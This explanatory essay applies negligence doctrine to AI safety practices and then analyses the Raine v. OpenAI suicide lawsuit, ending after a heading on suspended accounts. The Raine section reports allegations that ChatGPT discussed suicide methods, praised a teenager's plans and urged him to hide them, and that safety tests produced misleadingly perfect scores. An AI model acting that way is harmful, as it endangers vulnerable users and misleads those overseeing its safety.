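# Telling AI safety controls that reduce risk from compliance paperwork

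## How tort law connects a precaution to a harm

AI safety controls are measures developers use to try to make a particular harm less likely or less severe. Before releasing a model, a developer may run evaluations, which are planned tests of what the model can do or tends to do. It may pay people to attack the model so that engineers can fix the faults they find (red-teaming). It may filter what users type and what the model answers, or limit who can use the model. The largest developers also publish safety frameworks, which describe how they will assess and limit severe risks.

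Not all AI safety practices reduce risk. A filter that stops a model from giving out a nerve agent recipe can directly prevent harm. A report that the filter exists can't, though it may help people outside the company notice that the filter is bad. An evaluation can reduce risk if a bad result holds back the release, but not if the company just files the result as proof that it ran the test. Outsiders may not be able to tell which of these a company does.

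Courts have dealt with a version of this problem for about a century and a half. When one person neglects a precaution and another is harmed, a judge has to decide whether the neglect is connected to the harm. The rules come from tort law, the body of civil law under which injured people sue for compensation, and mostly from negligence, its most general branch. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Ramakrishnan expects tort law to govern the most advanced AI systems largely by default until legislatures adopt stronger rules.

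### The elements of negligence

A person who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty and breached it, that the breach caused an injury, and that the harm is of a kind the law covers.

People who sue over physical harm can usually establish that the defendant owed them a duty of care. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars, publishes summaries of American common law called Restatements, which are not binding until a court adopts them. Under Section 7 of its *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Liability for Physical and Emotional Harm*, anyone whose conduct creates a risk of physical harm is presumed to owe a duty of care (Stapleton, 2009). Tort Report (2009) describes a case in which Iowa's Supreme Court adopted the section. A thunderstorm had carried an unanchored trampoline onto a gravel road, and a driver who swerved to avoid it rolled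 his car in a ditch. The trial judge ruled that the trampoline's owners owed the driver no duty because the accident was too hard to foresee. The Supreme Court reversed, and excluded foreseeability from the question of whether a duty exists. AI developers likewise owe reasonable care to everyone their activities foreseeably put at risk, even without a contract, according to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024).

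Breach is the specific failure to take reasonable care that the claimant alleges. Under California's standard jury instruction, which Ramakrishnan reproduces, jurors decide without a formula how a reasonably careful person would have acted in the defendant's situation. Industry custom gives them some guidance. Van der Merwe and colleagues report that courts generally treat a failure to follow an industry's safety standards as strong evidence of carelessness. In AI, where standards are young, this means a practice can become a legal expectation because most developers follow it, before anyone has shown that it works.

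*New Duty and Causation Analysis* (Reynolds and Scales, 2010), an article for defence lawyers, reprints the test for the next element, causation, from section 26 of the Restatement. Conduct is a factual cause of a harm if the harm would not have happened without it. Lawyers call this a but-for cause. The test is easy to pass because every event has a great many but-for causes, including the defendant's birth. The law therefore also limits which of the resulting harms a careless person must pay for, and that limit depends on the risks that made the conduct careless.

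### The careless part of the conduct

Before that limit applies, the but-for test is easy to misapply, because a court must decide whether to imagine the absence of everything the defendant did or only of the careless part.

Wright (2003), in *The Grounds and Extent of Legal Responsibility*, holds that courts require the claimant to prove that the aspect of the conduct that made it wrongful, and not the conduct as a whole, was a cause of the injury. Wright calls this the tortious-aspect causation requirement. He illustrates it with an example that the drafters of the first two Restatements of tort law had used for a different rule, the risk-based limit on liability. He thinks the causal requirement resolves the case before that limit is needed. In the example, a man gives a loaded revolver to an eleven-year-old boy to carry to someone else. The boy drops the gun, which crushes a playmate's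 bare foot, goes off, and wounds the person who was to receive it. Handing over the revolver was a but-for cause of both injuries. But handing it over was careless because it was loaded, and the bullets contributed nothing to the crushed foot, since an empty revolver weighs nearly as much. The man is therefore liable only for the gunshot wound.

If a chatbot contributes to an injury, its release is almost always a but-for cause of that injury, but that fact barely helps a court decide liability. The plaintiff will claim that the developer released the model without some test, filter or warning, so the court has to ask whether that missing precaution would have prevented the injury.

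Section 29 of the Restatement then limits a defendant's liability to "those harms that result from the risks that made the actor's conduct tortious" (quoted in Garmisa 2021, *Court splits on rescue doctrine*). These harms make up the scope of risk. Older cases and many lawyers speak of "proximate cause" instead, a phrase the Restatement's drafters wanted to retire. One reason, according to the open-access casebook publisher H2O, is that defendants are often liable even though their act was not the closest cause of the injury in space or time. Under section 34, as Goldberg and Zipursky (2009) explain it, a defendant whose carelessness combines with a natural event, such as a storm, or with another person's independent act is still liable only for harms from the risks that made the conduct careless. For AI developers, that other person will often be a malicious user.

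Wright objects to the rule as drafted in 2003. That draft excluded "harm different from the harms whose risks made the actor's conduct tortious", so courts would have to compare a description of the foreseeable harm with a description of the harm that occurred. Wright thinks this comparison is both too strict and too loose. It is too strict because it would exclude people whom courts do compensate, such as a rescuer hurt while helping the first victim, and so needs a series of exceptions. It is too loose because it ignores how the harm came about. Suppose the falling revolver does not go off, but hits the playmate's foot and startles him into firing his own pistol and wounding someone. A gunshot wound is the kind of injury that makes it careless to give a child a loaded gun, but the bullets in the revolver played no part in this one. Comparing descriptions would make the man liable, while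 the causal requirement would correctly not.

The published version of section 29 refers to harms that "result from" the risks, which is closer to the language Wright preferred. The practical lesson is still that a harm can fit the description of a risk perfectly without being caused by the lack of the precaution.

### Sheep, pens and a falling tree

The classic case on the purpose of a precaution is *Gorris v Scott*, which the English Court of Exchequer decided on 22 April 1874. Petersen's case brief *Gorris v. Scott* gives the facts. Gorris hired Scott to carry sheep by ship. An order under the Contagious Diseases (Animals) Act required ships bringing sheep or cattle from foreign ports to divide the animals among pens of set dimensions, and Gorris alleged that Scott had not done so. A storm washed the sheep overboard. Pens might well have kept them on the ship, but Gorris lost because the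 Act was meant to stop animals from infecting one another. A later judgment, which appears on Alexi's legal-research page *Gorris v. Scott*, paraphrases the holding. The owner has no negligence claim for breach of a statutory rule if the damage is of a kind the statute was not meant to prevent, even if observing the rule might have prevented it. CALI's *Negligence Per Se and Res Ipsa Loquitur* explains that American courts apply much the same condition when they let a claimant prove carelessness from the breach of a safety statute.

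The claim in *Gorris* failed because it relied on the breach of one particular rule, the requirement for pens. A shipowner who leaves animals loose on deck in heavy weather may well be careless whether or not a rule requires pens, and drowning is a central risk of that carelessness.

Under Section 30 of the Restatement, a defendant is also not liable for a harm if the careless aspect of the conduct was of a type that does not generally increase the risk of that harm. Lawyers illustrate this rule with *Berry v. Borough of Sugar Notch*, which the Supreme Court of Pennsylvania decided in 1899. Berry was driving an electric streetcar through the borough in a violent windstorm, considerably faster than the eight miles an hour that a local ordinance allowed. As he passed under a large chestnut tree, the wind blew it down, and it crushed the roof of the car and injured him. He sued the borough for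 leaving the tree standing, so the speeding driver was the claimant rather than the defendant, and the borough raised his speed as a defence.

The borough argued that Berry's speeding was a cause of the accident, because at the speed limit he would have been somewhere else when the tree fell. This is true as a but-for claim, but the judges called the argument "somewhat sophistical". They said it was "the merest chance" that his speed had brought him under the tree at that moment. The same could have happened to a slow car, and an even faster one might have escaped. Speeding does not generally make a tree more likely to fall on a streetcar. More than a century later, the US Supreme Court described proximate cause similarly in *Paroline v. United States* (2014), in a passage that H2O's *Scope of the Risk* reproduces. The Court said the requirement excludes cases in which the link between conduct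 and result is so thin that "mere fortuity" describes it better.

The judges in *Berry* allowed that the answer might have been different if the tree had fallen ahead of the car, since a driver at high speed may be unable to stop. The breach, the tree and the storm would have been the same, but speeding would have raised the risk of the harm that resulted. The judges also conceded that Berry's speed may have made his injuries worse, but they saw no way for a jury to separate the damage he would have suffered at eight miles an hour from the damage he did suffer. Anyone who claims that a safety practice would have made a harm less severe, without preventing it, faces the same difficulty.

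The two cases fail for different reasons. Pens lower the chance of losing sheep in a storm, although the rule requiring them had another purpose, whereas a speed limit does not lower the chance of being under a tree when it falls. Either mismatch is enough for a court to reject the claim. The difference matters to someone who wants to know which practices reduce risk, because the pens would have been a good control against a hazard the legislature had not thought about.

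### Three questions for an AI practice

The doctrine yields three questions that one can put to any practice an AI developer has followed or neglected:

1. Is this harm one that the practice is there to prevent?
2. Does the practice generally lower the risk of that harm?
3. Would it have done so here?

The question of purpose comes from section 29 and *Gorris*, and the question of general effect from section 30 and *Berry*. The last question is but-for causation: whether the harm would still have happened if the missing practice had been in place, with nothing else changed.

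Suppose an AI developer's internal rules require a biology evaluation before every release, to test whether the model could help an untrained person make a dangerous pathogen. The company is behind schedule, so it skips the evaluation and releases the model. Two weeks later, a user who has spent several nights discussing suicide with the model harms himself, and his family sues. Their lawyers have found out about the skipped evaluation, which looks terrible for the company.

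The skipped evaluation does not help them much. It is meant to prevent biological misuse, and running it does not generally make conversations about suicide safer, since the testers ask about growing and handling microbes. Running it might still have prevented the injury in this case, because it would have delayed the model's release by a month and the user would not have had the model to talk to that night. But any delay of that length would have had the same effect, even one to redesign the logo. As with the streetcar, the skipped evaluation is a but-for cause only by an accident of timing.

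The family may have a good case on another breach. Suppose the developer also skipped a test of how the model responds over long conversations with people in distress. Self-harm is the harm that test is meant to prevent, so it falls within the scope of risk. The other two questions are still open: whether such testing generally leads to safer models, and whether this test would have exposed the fault in this model and led someone to fix it before release. A harm can fall within the scope of risk even if the precaution against it does nothing, so a developer that shows its practice is aimed at a harm has not yet shown that the practice reduces it.

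All three questions apply only if the claimant can name a practice. Ramakrishnan would relax that requirement when a model behaves in a way closely analogous to a crime or an intentional wrong, or clearly falls short of legitimate expectations of safety. He would let those cases go to a jury without further evidence of what the developer did wrong. Victims would recover damages more easily, but other developers would learn less from the verdicts, which need not identify any practice that would have made a difference.

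### Controls that only find problems

van der Merwe and colleagues give an example of misuse that contains a revealing detail. A company releases a powerful model without carefully evaluating its potential for misuse and without reasonably effective safeguards. A criminal uses it to write a computer worm, which causes millions of dollars of property damage. They then spell out the causal link: the criminal could not have done it without access to the model, or if the model had had effective safeguards. The missing evaluation has dropped out. They were right to leave it there, because an evaluation on its own would not have stopped the worm.

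Access limits and safeguards are preventive controls, which directly block the path to a harm. Evaluations and red-teaming are detective controls, which find problems but lower risk only if someone then acts on the findings. The people who receive those findings may have a launch date to meet, which can discourage them from acting.

The effect of a detective control on a given fault is therefore a product of chances:

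chance that it finds the fault × chance that someone acts on the finding × chance that the fix works

Each chance assumes that the previous step succeeded. This breakdown is useful, though it is not a legal formula that courts must apply. Suppose an evaluation finds a certain fault nine times in ten, the developer acts on three findings in ten, and seven fixes in ten work. The practice then eliminates the fault in about 19% of cases (0.9 × 0.3 × 0.7). A perfect test would raise that to 21%, while keeping the old test and acting on six findings in ten would raise it to 38%. If the developer never acted on findings, the figure would be zero however good the test. Money spent on a better test is therefore mostly wasted when the main weakness is how managers respond to the results.

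A claimant can struggle to prove causation even when each link in the chain is likely. A civil court normally wants proof that the missing precaution would more likely than not have averted the harm, though judges sometimes ease that burden. If the three chances are 90%, 80% and 70%, their product is 50.4%, just above the 50% threshold.

The decomposition measures the main way testing lowers risk, but it misses some effects. Engineers who know that a test is coming may build the model differently, so that the fault never arises. The decomposition can also overstate the benefit of testing, because a user or a journalist might have found the same fault a week later, in which case the evaluation only sped up its discovery by that week.

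Liability also affects the first link. Companies already have a reason not to look too hard for dangers in their own products, because bad news hurts their reputation. Ramakrishnan warns that the prospect of lawsuits can strengthen that reason. A developer can cite its testing as proof of diligence, but it is in a much worse position if the testing found the fault and nobody fixed it. The threat of liability therefore encourages developers to act on what they find, but it may also lead some of them to look less carefully. Ramakrishnan considers this one of the main reasons tort law cannot govern AI without regulation.

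### What a precaution costs and what it removes

Reasonable care involves weighing what a precaution costs against the risk it removes, so nobody has to take every precaution that would lower a risk. Ramakrishnan illustrates this with invented numbers. A developer faces a 2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage, and it can choose among three safety regimes. A basic regime costs $10 million and lowers the chance to 1%, an advanced one costs $50 million and lowers it to 0.5%, and a comprehensive one costs $200 million and lowers it to 0.1%. The expected harm is the chance multiplied by the damage. If each price is the total for its regime, each step up compares as follows.

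| Regime | Chance of catastrophe | Expected harm | Extra cost of this step | Expected harm removed by this step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2% | $4 billion | – | – |
| Basic | 1% | $2 billion | $10 million | $2 billion |
| Advanced | 0.5% | $1 billion | $40 million | $1 billion |
| Comprehensive | 0.1% | $200 million | $150 million | $800 million |

Every step saves society far more in expected harm than it costs, though the return on each dollar spent falls from $200 to $25 to a little over $5 at the last step. By this calculation, a developer that stopped at the advanced regime would have failed to take reasonable care.

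The developer in Ramakrishnan's example has assets of only $5 billion, so it cannot lose more than that, whatever the damage. Under strict liability, where a defendant pays even if it was careful, the basic regime is worth buying because it costs $10 million and cuts the company's own expected loss from $100 million to $50 million. The advanced regime would cost another $40 million but save only another $25 million, so the company stops at basic. Under negligence, a developer that has taken reasonable care pays nothing. If courts accept the advanced regime and nothing less as reasonable care, the company upgrades, because spending $50 million to avoid liability is better than keeping the basic regime at a total expected cost of $60 million.

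Ramakrishnan finds a significant incentive to adopt the comprehensive regime as well, and says that its strength depends on how closely courts track the reductions in risk. On these figures, the threat of a judgment alone is too weak an incentive. If courts required the comprehensive regime, the company would have to spend $200 million to avoid an expected cost of $60 million, and a purely rational company would risk the judgment instead. Damage to its reputation might change that decision.

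The example also assumes that the developer knows a certain package of measures reduces the risk from 1% to 0.5%. That kind of number is the hardest part to get, and real developers seldom have it. Without some estimate of how much risk a practice removes, they can't weigh its benefit against its cost. A practice that removes no risk fails that comparison however little it costs. The general duty of care gives developers no reason to adopt such a practice, though a statute may still require it.

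### How broadly to describe the risk

The method depends on how "the risk" is defined, and lawyers can define it broadly or narrowly. Abungu (2026), in *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, expects this to be the main dispute in cases about AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little or no human supervision. In one of his examples, an agent that controls home appliances turns on the electric stove while the resident sleeps and sets fire to something nearby. The injured resident will argue that the risk was physical injury from a malfunctioning agent, which anyone could have foreseen. The developer will define the risk as the exact sequence of computations and events that led to the fire, and argue that this sequence was unforeseeable.

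Whether a harm falls within the scope of a risk can depend on how the risk is described, a problem much older than AI. In *Hill ex rel. Hill v. Damm* (Iowa Court of Appeals, 2011), parents sued a bus company after their thirteen-year-old daughter got off at the wrong school bus stop and was murdered. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, and on appeal the parents disputed the ruling that the murder lay outside the scope of the risk. The murder falls within that scope if the risk of letting a child off at the wrong stop is that she will come to harm with no adult to protect her, but outside it if the risk is that she will have a long walk beside a busy road. The text of section 29 does not settle which description to use. Van der Merwe and colleagues call foreseeability "somewhat nebulous and pliable", and add that courts sometimes declare an injury unforeseeable because they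 think it unfair or undesirable to make the defendant pay.

Most scholars who have considered AI think courts should describe the risk broadly. According to Abungu, law professor Gabriel Weil would hold developers liable if they could reasonably anticipate the general risk, even if not the specific harm, and legal scholar Maarten Herbosch thinks it is enough that the category of harm was foreseeable. Abungu would make the change earlier, when courts decide whether a duty exists. In states that still use foreseeability to decide this, he would have courts accept as foreseeable that autonomous agents may injure people through misalignment (the pursuit of goals their makers did not intend), malfunction or misuse. He argues that developers chose to build opaque systems, often in exchange for better performance, and should not be able to use that opacity as an excuse. He would keep the closer,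 fact-by-fact inquiry for breach and proximate cause, so that liability does not become unlimited.

That division of labour seems sensible, but it mostly postpones the difficulty. A broad category gets the claimant into court, but somebody must later decide which risks made this particular omission careless. A category as wide as "injury from an inadequately tested model" would let the claimant in the self-harm case rely on the skipped biology evaluation. The design of the evaluation helps narrow the choice. Its questions, scoring method and criterion for failure all concern pathogens, and its designers had to decide what to look for, usually well before a lawsuit could influence how they described it. The causal requirement also helps, because however broadly a lawyer describes the risk, the missing evaluation must have contributed something to the injury other than a delay.

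Ramakrishnan reports and disputes a more radical doubt raised by Weil, who argues that current science may be unable to predict or prevent some dangerous behaviour in AI models, and that a court could not then identify a reasonable precaution the developer should have taken. Ramakrishnan replies that releasing the model at all can be careless if the residual risk (the risk that remains with the controls working) is too large. He also looked for a case in which a developer had defended itself by arguing that its model's dangerous behaviour was impossible to predict or prevent, and found none. In every case the developer said that it had taken reasonable precautions.

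## Shortened safety testing: Raine v. OpenAI

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide on 11 April 2025, after seven months of increasingly heavy use of ChatGPT. That August his parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. Among other things, they allege that OpenAI cut months of planned safety testing to one week so that it could launch GPT-4o, the model Adam used, a day before Google presented a rival. If that is true, OpenAI looks careless, but it is much harder to establish whether the lost testing time had anything to do with Adam's death.

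### The two accounts

The family's account comes from the *First Amended Complaint* by their law firm, Edelson PC, and consists of allegations that OpenAI disputes. Adam began using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and brought up suicide late that autumn. By March 2025 he was spending nearly four hours a day on it. The lawyers quote replies that discussed methods, praised his plans and offered help with a note to his parents. When he wrote that he wanted someone to find evidence of his plan and stop him, ChatGPT urged him to keep it hidden.

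OpenAI filed its answer on 25 November 2025, denying that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes its argument that Adam had shown serious risk factors for years before he first used ChatGPT. According to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*, the company also says that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release and that Adam tried to get around its guardrails. It partly blames his "failure to heed warnings" and other people's failure to respond to his distress. It also invokes Section 230, a federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI adds that the family's original complaint quoted the chats selectively.

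The case is still pending. In February 2026, the San Francisco Superior Court joined it with eleven other suits against OpenAI, over the Raines' opposition, and halted most proceedings until a trial judge took over (*Order Re*, 2026). By 1 December 2026, the group had grown to 33 suits before Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight to a San Francisco Courtroom*, published the same day, describes families still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible. Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026) reports that eight state attorneys general brought their own suits in October.

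A central dispute is whether ChatGPT is a product or a service. Courts have already faced this question with other online platforms, as National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) notes. OpenAI argues that ChatGPT is a service. If the court agrees, the family loses its strict product liability claims and has to rely mainly on negligence. The family would then have to show what a careful company would have done differently, and that this would have changed what happened to Adam.

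### What the missing weeks would have covered

The evidence for the one-week allegation is press reports and remarks by employees. The most specific remark comes from OpenAI's preparedness team, which conceded that the testing of GPT-4o was "squeezed" and "not the best way to do it". But that team evaluates catastrophic risks. If those were the evaluations OpenAI rushed, the family has the same problem as the claimants who relied on a skipped biology test, because the tests were not designed to detect the harm that occurred.

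The family also alleges that safety staff asked for more time for red-teaming and that Altman personally overruled them. This allegation helps the family's case more, because a red-teamer can pose as a distressed teenager and keep talking for hours. The family would still have to show that someone planned such a test. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegation about the single week on behalf of another family, but this does not show which tests OpenAI dropped.

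Extra testing time alone would not have kept GPT-4o away from Adam either. OpenAI launched it on 13 May 2024, almost eleven months before he died in April 2025, and the family says the original plan was to release it later in 2024. The family's case on testing therefore depends on what the testers would have found.

They might have found nothing if they asked only short questions. The family's lawyers infer that this happened, based on GPT-4o's scores in the system card for GPT-5, a document on the later model's safety that OpenAI published in August 2025. In the category for self-harm instructions, GPT-4o scored 100% on tests with a single prompt and 73.5% on tests with several rounds of conversation. The lawyers conclude that OpenAI had evaluated GPT-4o "almost entirely through isolated, one-off prompts".

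That is a reasonable inference about the scored tests, but red-teamers may have tried longer conversations by hand. OpenAI's August 2024 system card for GPT-4o reports that outside red-teamers began work in early March of that year and that some held conversations of several turns, so the account of a single week of testing is too simple. The card doesn't establish that anyone tested the setting in which Adam was harmed, since several turns are far fewer than the 300 or more messages he sent in a day near the end of his life.

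On the day the family sued, OpenAI published a post acknowledging that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". It explained that ChatGPT might correctly mention a suicide hotline at first but, after many messages, give an answer that the safeguards should have blocked. OpenAI wrote that it had learned this "over time" but gave no date. This is compatible with its claim of thorough mental health testing, because the testing could have been thorough while the test conversations were still too short.

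Testing longer conversations would probably have exposed the fault quickly. If GPT-4o failed at launch in 26.5% of conversations, as it did in the 2025 test, a tester who tried ten independent conversations would have had about a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure (1 − 0.735¹⁰). Ten conversations fit easily into a week. Months of testing with single prompts could still have produced scores of 100%. These figures are only a rough guide, because the two tests used different prompts and OpenAI updated GPT-4o after its launch. Still, the design of the testing appears to have mattered far more than its length.

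The family has a second theory, which is hard to reconcile with the first. From 2022, OpenAI's guidelines required ChatGPT to refuse requests for self-harm content. Five days before GPT-4o's launch, the company replaced them with the Model Spec, a rulebook for how its models should behave. Under the new rules, ChatGPT should let users feel heard, offer crisis resources, and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, two months before Adam's death, OpenAI also removed self-harm from its list of disallowed content, though the rules still prohibited the model from encouraging or enabling it.

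Edelson PC calls talk of safeguards that weaken in long chats a "distraction" from this decision to drop the refusal rule. But many of the replies quoted in the complaint would break even the looser rule against enabling self-harm, which suggests that the safeguards failed as well. If dropping the rule were the only problem, a longer test would have shown the model doing roughly what OpenAI wanted and found no fault to report.

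### From a bad result to a safer model

Even if a tester had seen the failure in May 2024, the family's own evidence makes it doubtful that anyone would have acted on it. According to that evidence, managers set the launch date first, overruled their safety staff and, in one employee's words, planned the launch party "prior to knowing if it was safe to launch". The better the family proves this, the more easily OpenAI can argue that one more bad result would have changed nothing.

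English law has rejected a version of that argument. In *Bolitho v City and Hackney Health Authority* (1997), a doctor failed to attend a sick child, and the defence argued that even if she had come, she would not have given him the treatment that could have saved him. The House of Lords held that defendants cannot escape liability by claiming that they would have been careless at the next step too. The health authority still won, because withholding the treatment would have been medically defensible. The decision doesn't bind a California court, but a court that followed the same reasoning would consider what a careful developer would have done with the result, rather than what Altman would have done.

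To prove causation, the family must also identify a remedy that works. In October 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues". The family denies that OpenAI has mitigated anything and calls the company's new measures cosmetic, although it could treat his statement as an admission that a remedy was within reach. The family's main candidate for a remedy is the old refusal rule. Whether flat refusals make suicide less likely is an empirical question, and the clinicians the family cites instead recommended a message that ChatGPT is not human, with a referral to a crisis line.

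Finally, the family has to show that Adam would have lived if the model had been safer, which is the but-for test. They plead that OpenAI's failures were a "substantial factor" in his death, which is California's usual wording but does not normally replace that test. OpenAI relies on Adam's history, and the family's complaint quotes him as writing that he had been suicidal since he was about eleven. This history makes the but-for test harder to meet, but his death is still within the scope of the risk because crisis safeguards exist for people with such a history.

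This last step adds a fourth probability to the three that determine whether testing removes a fault. If the family persuaded a jury that finding the fault, acting on it and fixing it were each 85% likely, and that a fixed model would have had an 80% chance of saving Adam, the four probabilities would multiply to 49%, and the family would narrowly lose.

### Flags, referrals and terms of use

The automatic flags avoid much of this difficulty, because OpenAI's software had already found the problem. By the family's count, it flagged 377 of Adam's messages for self-harm, 181 of them with confidence above 50% and 23 with confidence above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. No flag stopped a conversation, although OpenAI evidently could block requests, since ChatGPT refused those for copyrighted text. If the allegation is accurate, the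 flags were a detective control that nobody acted on.

The right response is less obvious. The last image Adam uploaded, hours before his death, scored 0% for self-harm, so a filter that judged each item separately would have let it through. A rule that counted each user's flags would have identified him weeks earlier.

OpenAI could reply that it cannot act on every flag. The complaint cites the company's claim that its software detects self-harm content with up to 99.8% accuracy, and lawyers in the coordinated cases put ChatGPT's users at more than 700 million a week. If each user sent one message and the software misjudged one in 500, it would make 1.4 million mistakes a week. That is a good reason not to call the police over a single flag, but a much weaker reason to do nothing about hundreds of flags on one account, particularly when, as the family alleges, ChatGPT's memory feature had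 recorded that the user was 16.

Ending the conversation might have achieved little, since Adam could have opened another. An alert to his parents would probably have had a better chance of saving him, because they did not know what he was writing and he had written that he wanted someone to stop him. Teenagers who expect such alerts may confide less in a chatbot, which would leave OpenAI with fewer flags to act on. But Adam's messages are unusually direct evidence that an alert could have helped him.

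OpenAI's main evidence of care is that ChatGPT directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times. Carrier Management (2025) quotes the filing as saying that it sent him to "crisis resources and trusted individuals". A referral is a preventive control, but it works only if the user follows it. After the first few dozen referrals, there was little reason to expect the next one to work, and by the family's account other replies were telling him not to confide in his mother. OpenAI can use the number to help show that it had not ignored the hazard, but the number also means that ChatGPT gave crisis responses more than 100 times without anything else happening.

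The total number of referrals also doesn't show when they occurred. If most came early in conversations and became rarer as the chats went on, they would support the view that the safeguards wore off. OpenAI's point that Adam tried to get around the guardrails also does little to show that they were adequate, since safeguards for teenagers in crisis have to work even when those teenagers try to get around them.

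The terms of use could not plausibly have prevented this death. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says teen's 'misuse' of ChatGPT is to blame for his suicide* quotes OpenAI's argument that its policies prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm. A contract is unlikely to deter a person who is planning to die. The clause could lower risk if OpenAI enforced it, such as by suspending accounts, but according to the family, OpenAI instructed the model in its Model Spec to stay in the conversation. The clause may help OpenAI's legal defence by shifting some of the blame to Adam, but it did nothing to protect him.

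### The scorecard

A developer accused of careless testing can also point to the results it has published. OpenAI's system card for GPT-4o contains a scorecard that rates the model's risk in cybersecurity, biological threats, persuasion and autonomy. The scorecard doesn't cover self-harm, so it is almost no evidence that OpenAI took care over that hazard.

The score of 100% for self-harm instructions is more relevant because it concerns the right harm. But it measures how the model answers a single question, and Adam's conversations ran for months. Such a score may even make the company less careful, because a manager who sees 100% has no reason to delay a release or pay for a harder test, but might ask why if the score were missing. The family accuses OpenAI of having "manufactured the illusion of perfect safety scores". This criticism can hold without any intent to deceive, since a test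 of the wrong setting would mislead managers just as much if it were run in good faith.

OpenAI will have to produce the mental health tests it calls thorough if it wants to defend its testing with more than a scorecard. The useful details are how long the test conversations lasted, what counted as a failure, and what result would have held back the launch.

### Would strict liability solve the problem?

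Law professor Gabriel Weil favors strict liability partly because claimants struggle to prove what a missing precaution would have changed. Under a general strict liability rule, the Raines would have to prove that ChatGPT caused Adam's death, but they would not have to name the test OpenAI should have run or guess how its managers would have reacted. The strict product liability they have pleaded is narrower because it also requires them to identify a defect in the model, though not a careless decision behind it.

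Ramakrishnan, who defends negligence law, replies that its rules already allow for such gaps in the evidence, citing the heeding presumption and *Zuchowicz v. United States*.

The heeding presumption comes from cases about missing warnings. An injured person can rarely prove that they would have read and obeyed a warning that nobody gave, so many courts presume that they would have and leave the defendant to show otherwise. The presumption fits well with the Raines' claim that a warning about ChatGPT's weakening safeguards would have led them to monitor or stop Adam's use of it. OpenAI can answer that Adam ignored the warnings he received, but that isn't evidence of how his parents would have responded to one.

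The Raines may not benefit from this presumption in California. In *Motus v. Pfizer* (2001), a federal court there declined to apply it to a widow's claim that an antidepressant caused her husband's suicide. Her claim failed because the prescribing doctor had not read the warnings Pfizer did provide.

To extend the presumption to tests, a court would have to presume that a developer heeds its own results, as it presumes that a patient heeds a label. That would be fair for a developer with a record of delaying releases after bad results. But the Raines are trying to prove that OpenAI had the opposite habit, so they would need the court to presume what a careful developer would do, as in *Bolitho*.

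A federal appeals court went further in *Zuchowicz* in 1998. Staff at a naval hospital had prescribed Patricia Zuchowicz a drug at twice the maximum recommended dose, and she developed a rare lung disease that killed her. Experts could connect the disease to the drug, but the tortious-aspect problem arose again: it was harder to show that the excess had caused the disease, because the proper dose might have done the same. The court held that if an act is careless because it raises the chance of a certain kind of mishap, and that kind of mishap happens, a judge or jury may find that the carelessness caused it. Where the causal link is strong, the defendant has to produce evidence against it.

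The reasoning in *Zuchowicz* supports the Raines' argument about the flags. Leaving a suicidal 16-year-old alone with a chatbot after hundreds of flags is careless because he might kill himself, and he did. The reasoning also applies to safeguards that fail in long conversations. It is weaker for the shortened testing, because the overdose in *Zuchowicz* acted directly on the body, while a missing test raises the risk only through the decisions of people who might have ignored the result. If a few more weeks of testing would have lowered the chance of such a death by a few per cent, the death is weak evidence that the lost weeks caused it. *Zuchowicz* also does not help with the prior question of whether ChatGPT contributed to the death at all, because the experts in that case had already linked the drug to the disease.

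Weil's argument is therefore stronger on the length of testing, and Ramakrishnan's is stronger on the flags and the safeguards. Under strict liability, OpenAI could still argue that Adam would have died anyway. But strict liability also helps separate working controls from paperwork. A test report that changed nothing still helps a developer look careful in a negligence case, but it has no value in court under strict liability, so the developer has reason to pay only for measures that prevent harm. The *Zuchowicz* inference would give negligence a little of the same effect, because a developer could not benefit from having no record of what a test it didn't run would have found.

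### What discovery could show

OpenAI holds much of the missing evidence, and the family can demand it in discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over relevant documents. The failure to act on the flags is most clearly linked to the harm, followed by the missing test of long conversations and then the dropped refusal rule, whose effect on suicidal users is uncertain. The shortened schedule ranks last, unless the records show that it prevented the tests that Adam needed.

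| Omission | Evidence that would connect it to the death |
|---|---|
| No response to repeated flags | Proposals to alert parents or staff, and the reasons OpenAI rejected them; outcomes for users after any alerts it has sent since |
| No test of long conversations | Test plans and transcripts from 2024; the date on which engineers first saw safeguards weaken; earlier releases that a bad result delayed |
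| Dropped refusal rule | Training records that show when GPT-4o began to follow the new rule; how users at risk behaved before and after |
| Shortened schedule | A list of the tests that OpenAI dropped, and whether any involved users in distress |

The date in the second row could change the case. If OpenAI's engineers knew by the end of 2024 that the safeguards weakened in long chats, the argument over testing before the launch would hardly matter. The company would have known in time to help Adam, and its breach would be failing to fix the fault.

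The family could also ask for an experiment that was impossible in the case of the streetcar and the falling tree. If OpenAI has kept the version of GPT-4o that Adam used, experts could run his messages many times through that version and through a copy with the missing safeguard added, then compare the replies. The later part of the test would be partly artificial, because Adam wrote those messages in response to answers that a safer model might not have given. But the first point where the two versions diverged would show when the safeguard would have taken effect, and how many weeks before Adam's death that was.

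## Blocking dangerous users: suspended accounts and restricted models

The most direct way to act on a flag is to shut the user's account. In August 2025 OpenAI shut the account of a man who was stalking his former girlfriend, then restored it the next day. She sued the company in San Francisco in April 2026 under the name Jane Doe.

### The account that came back

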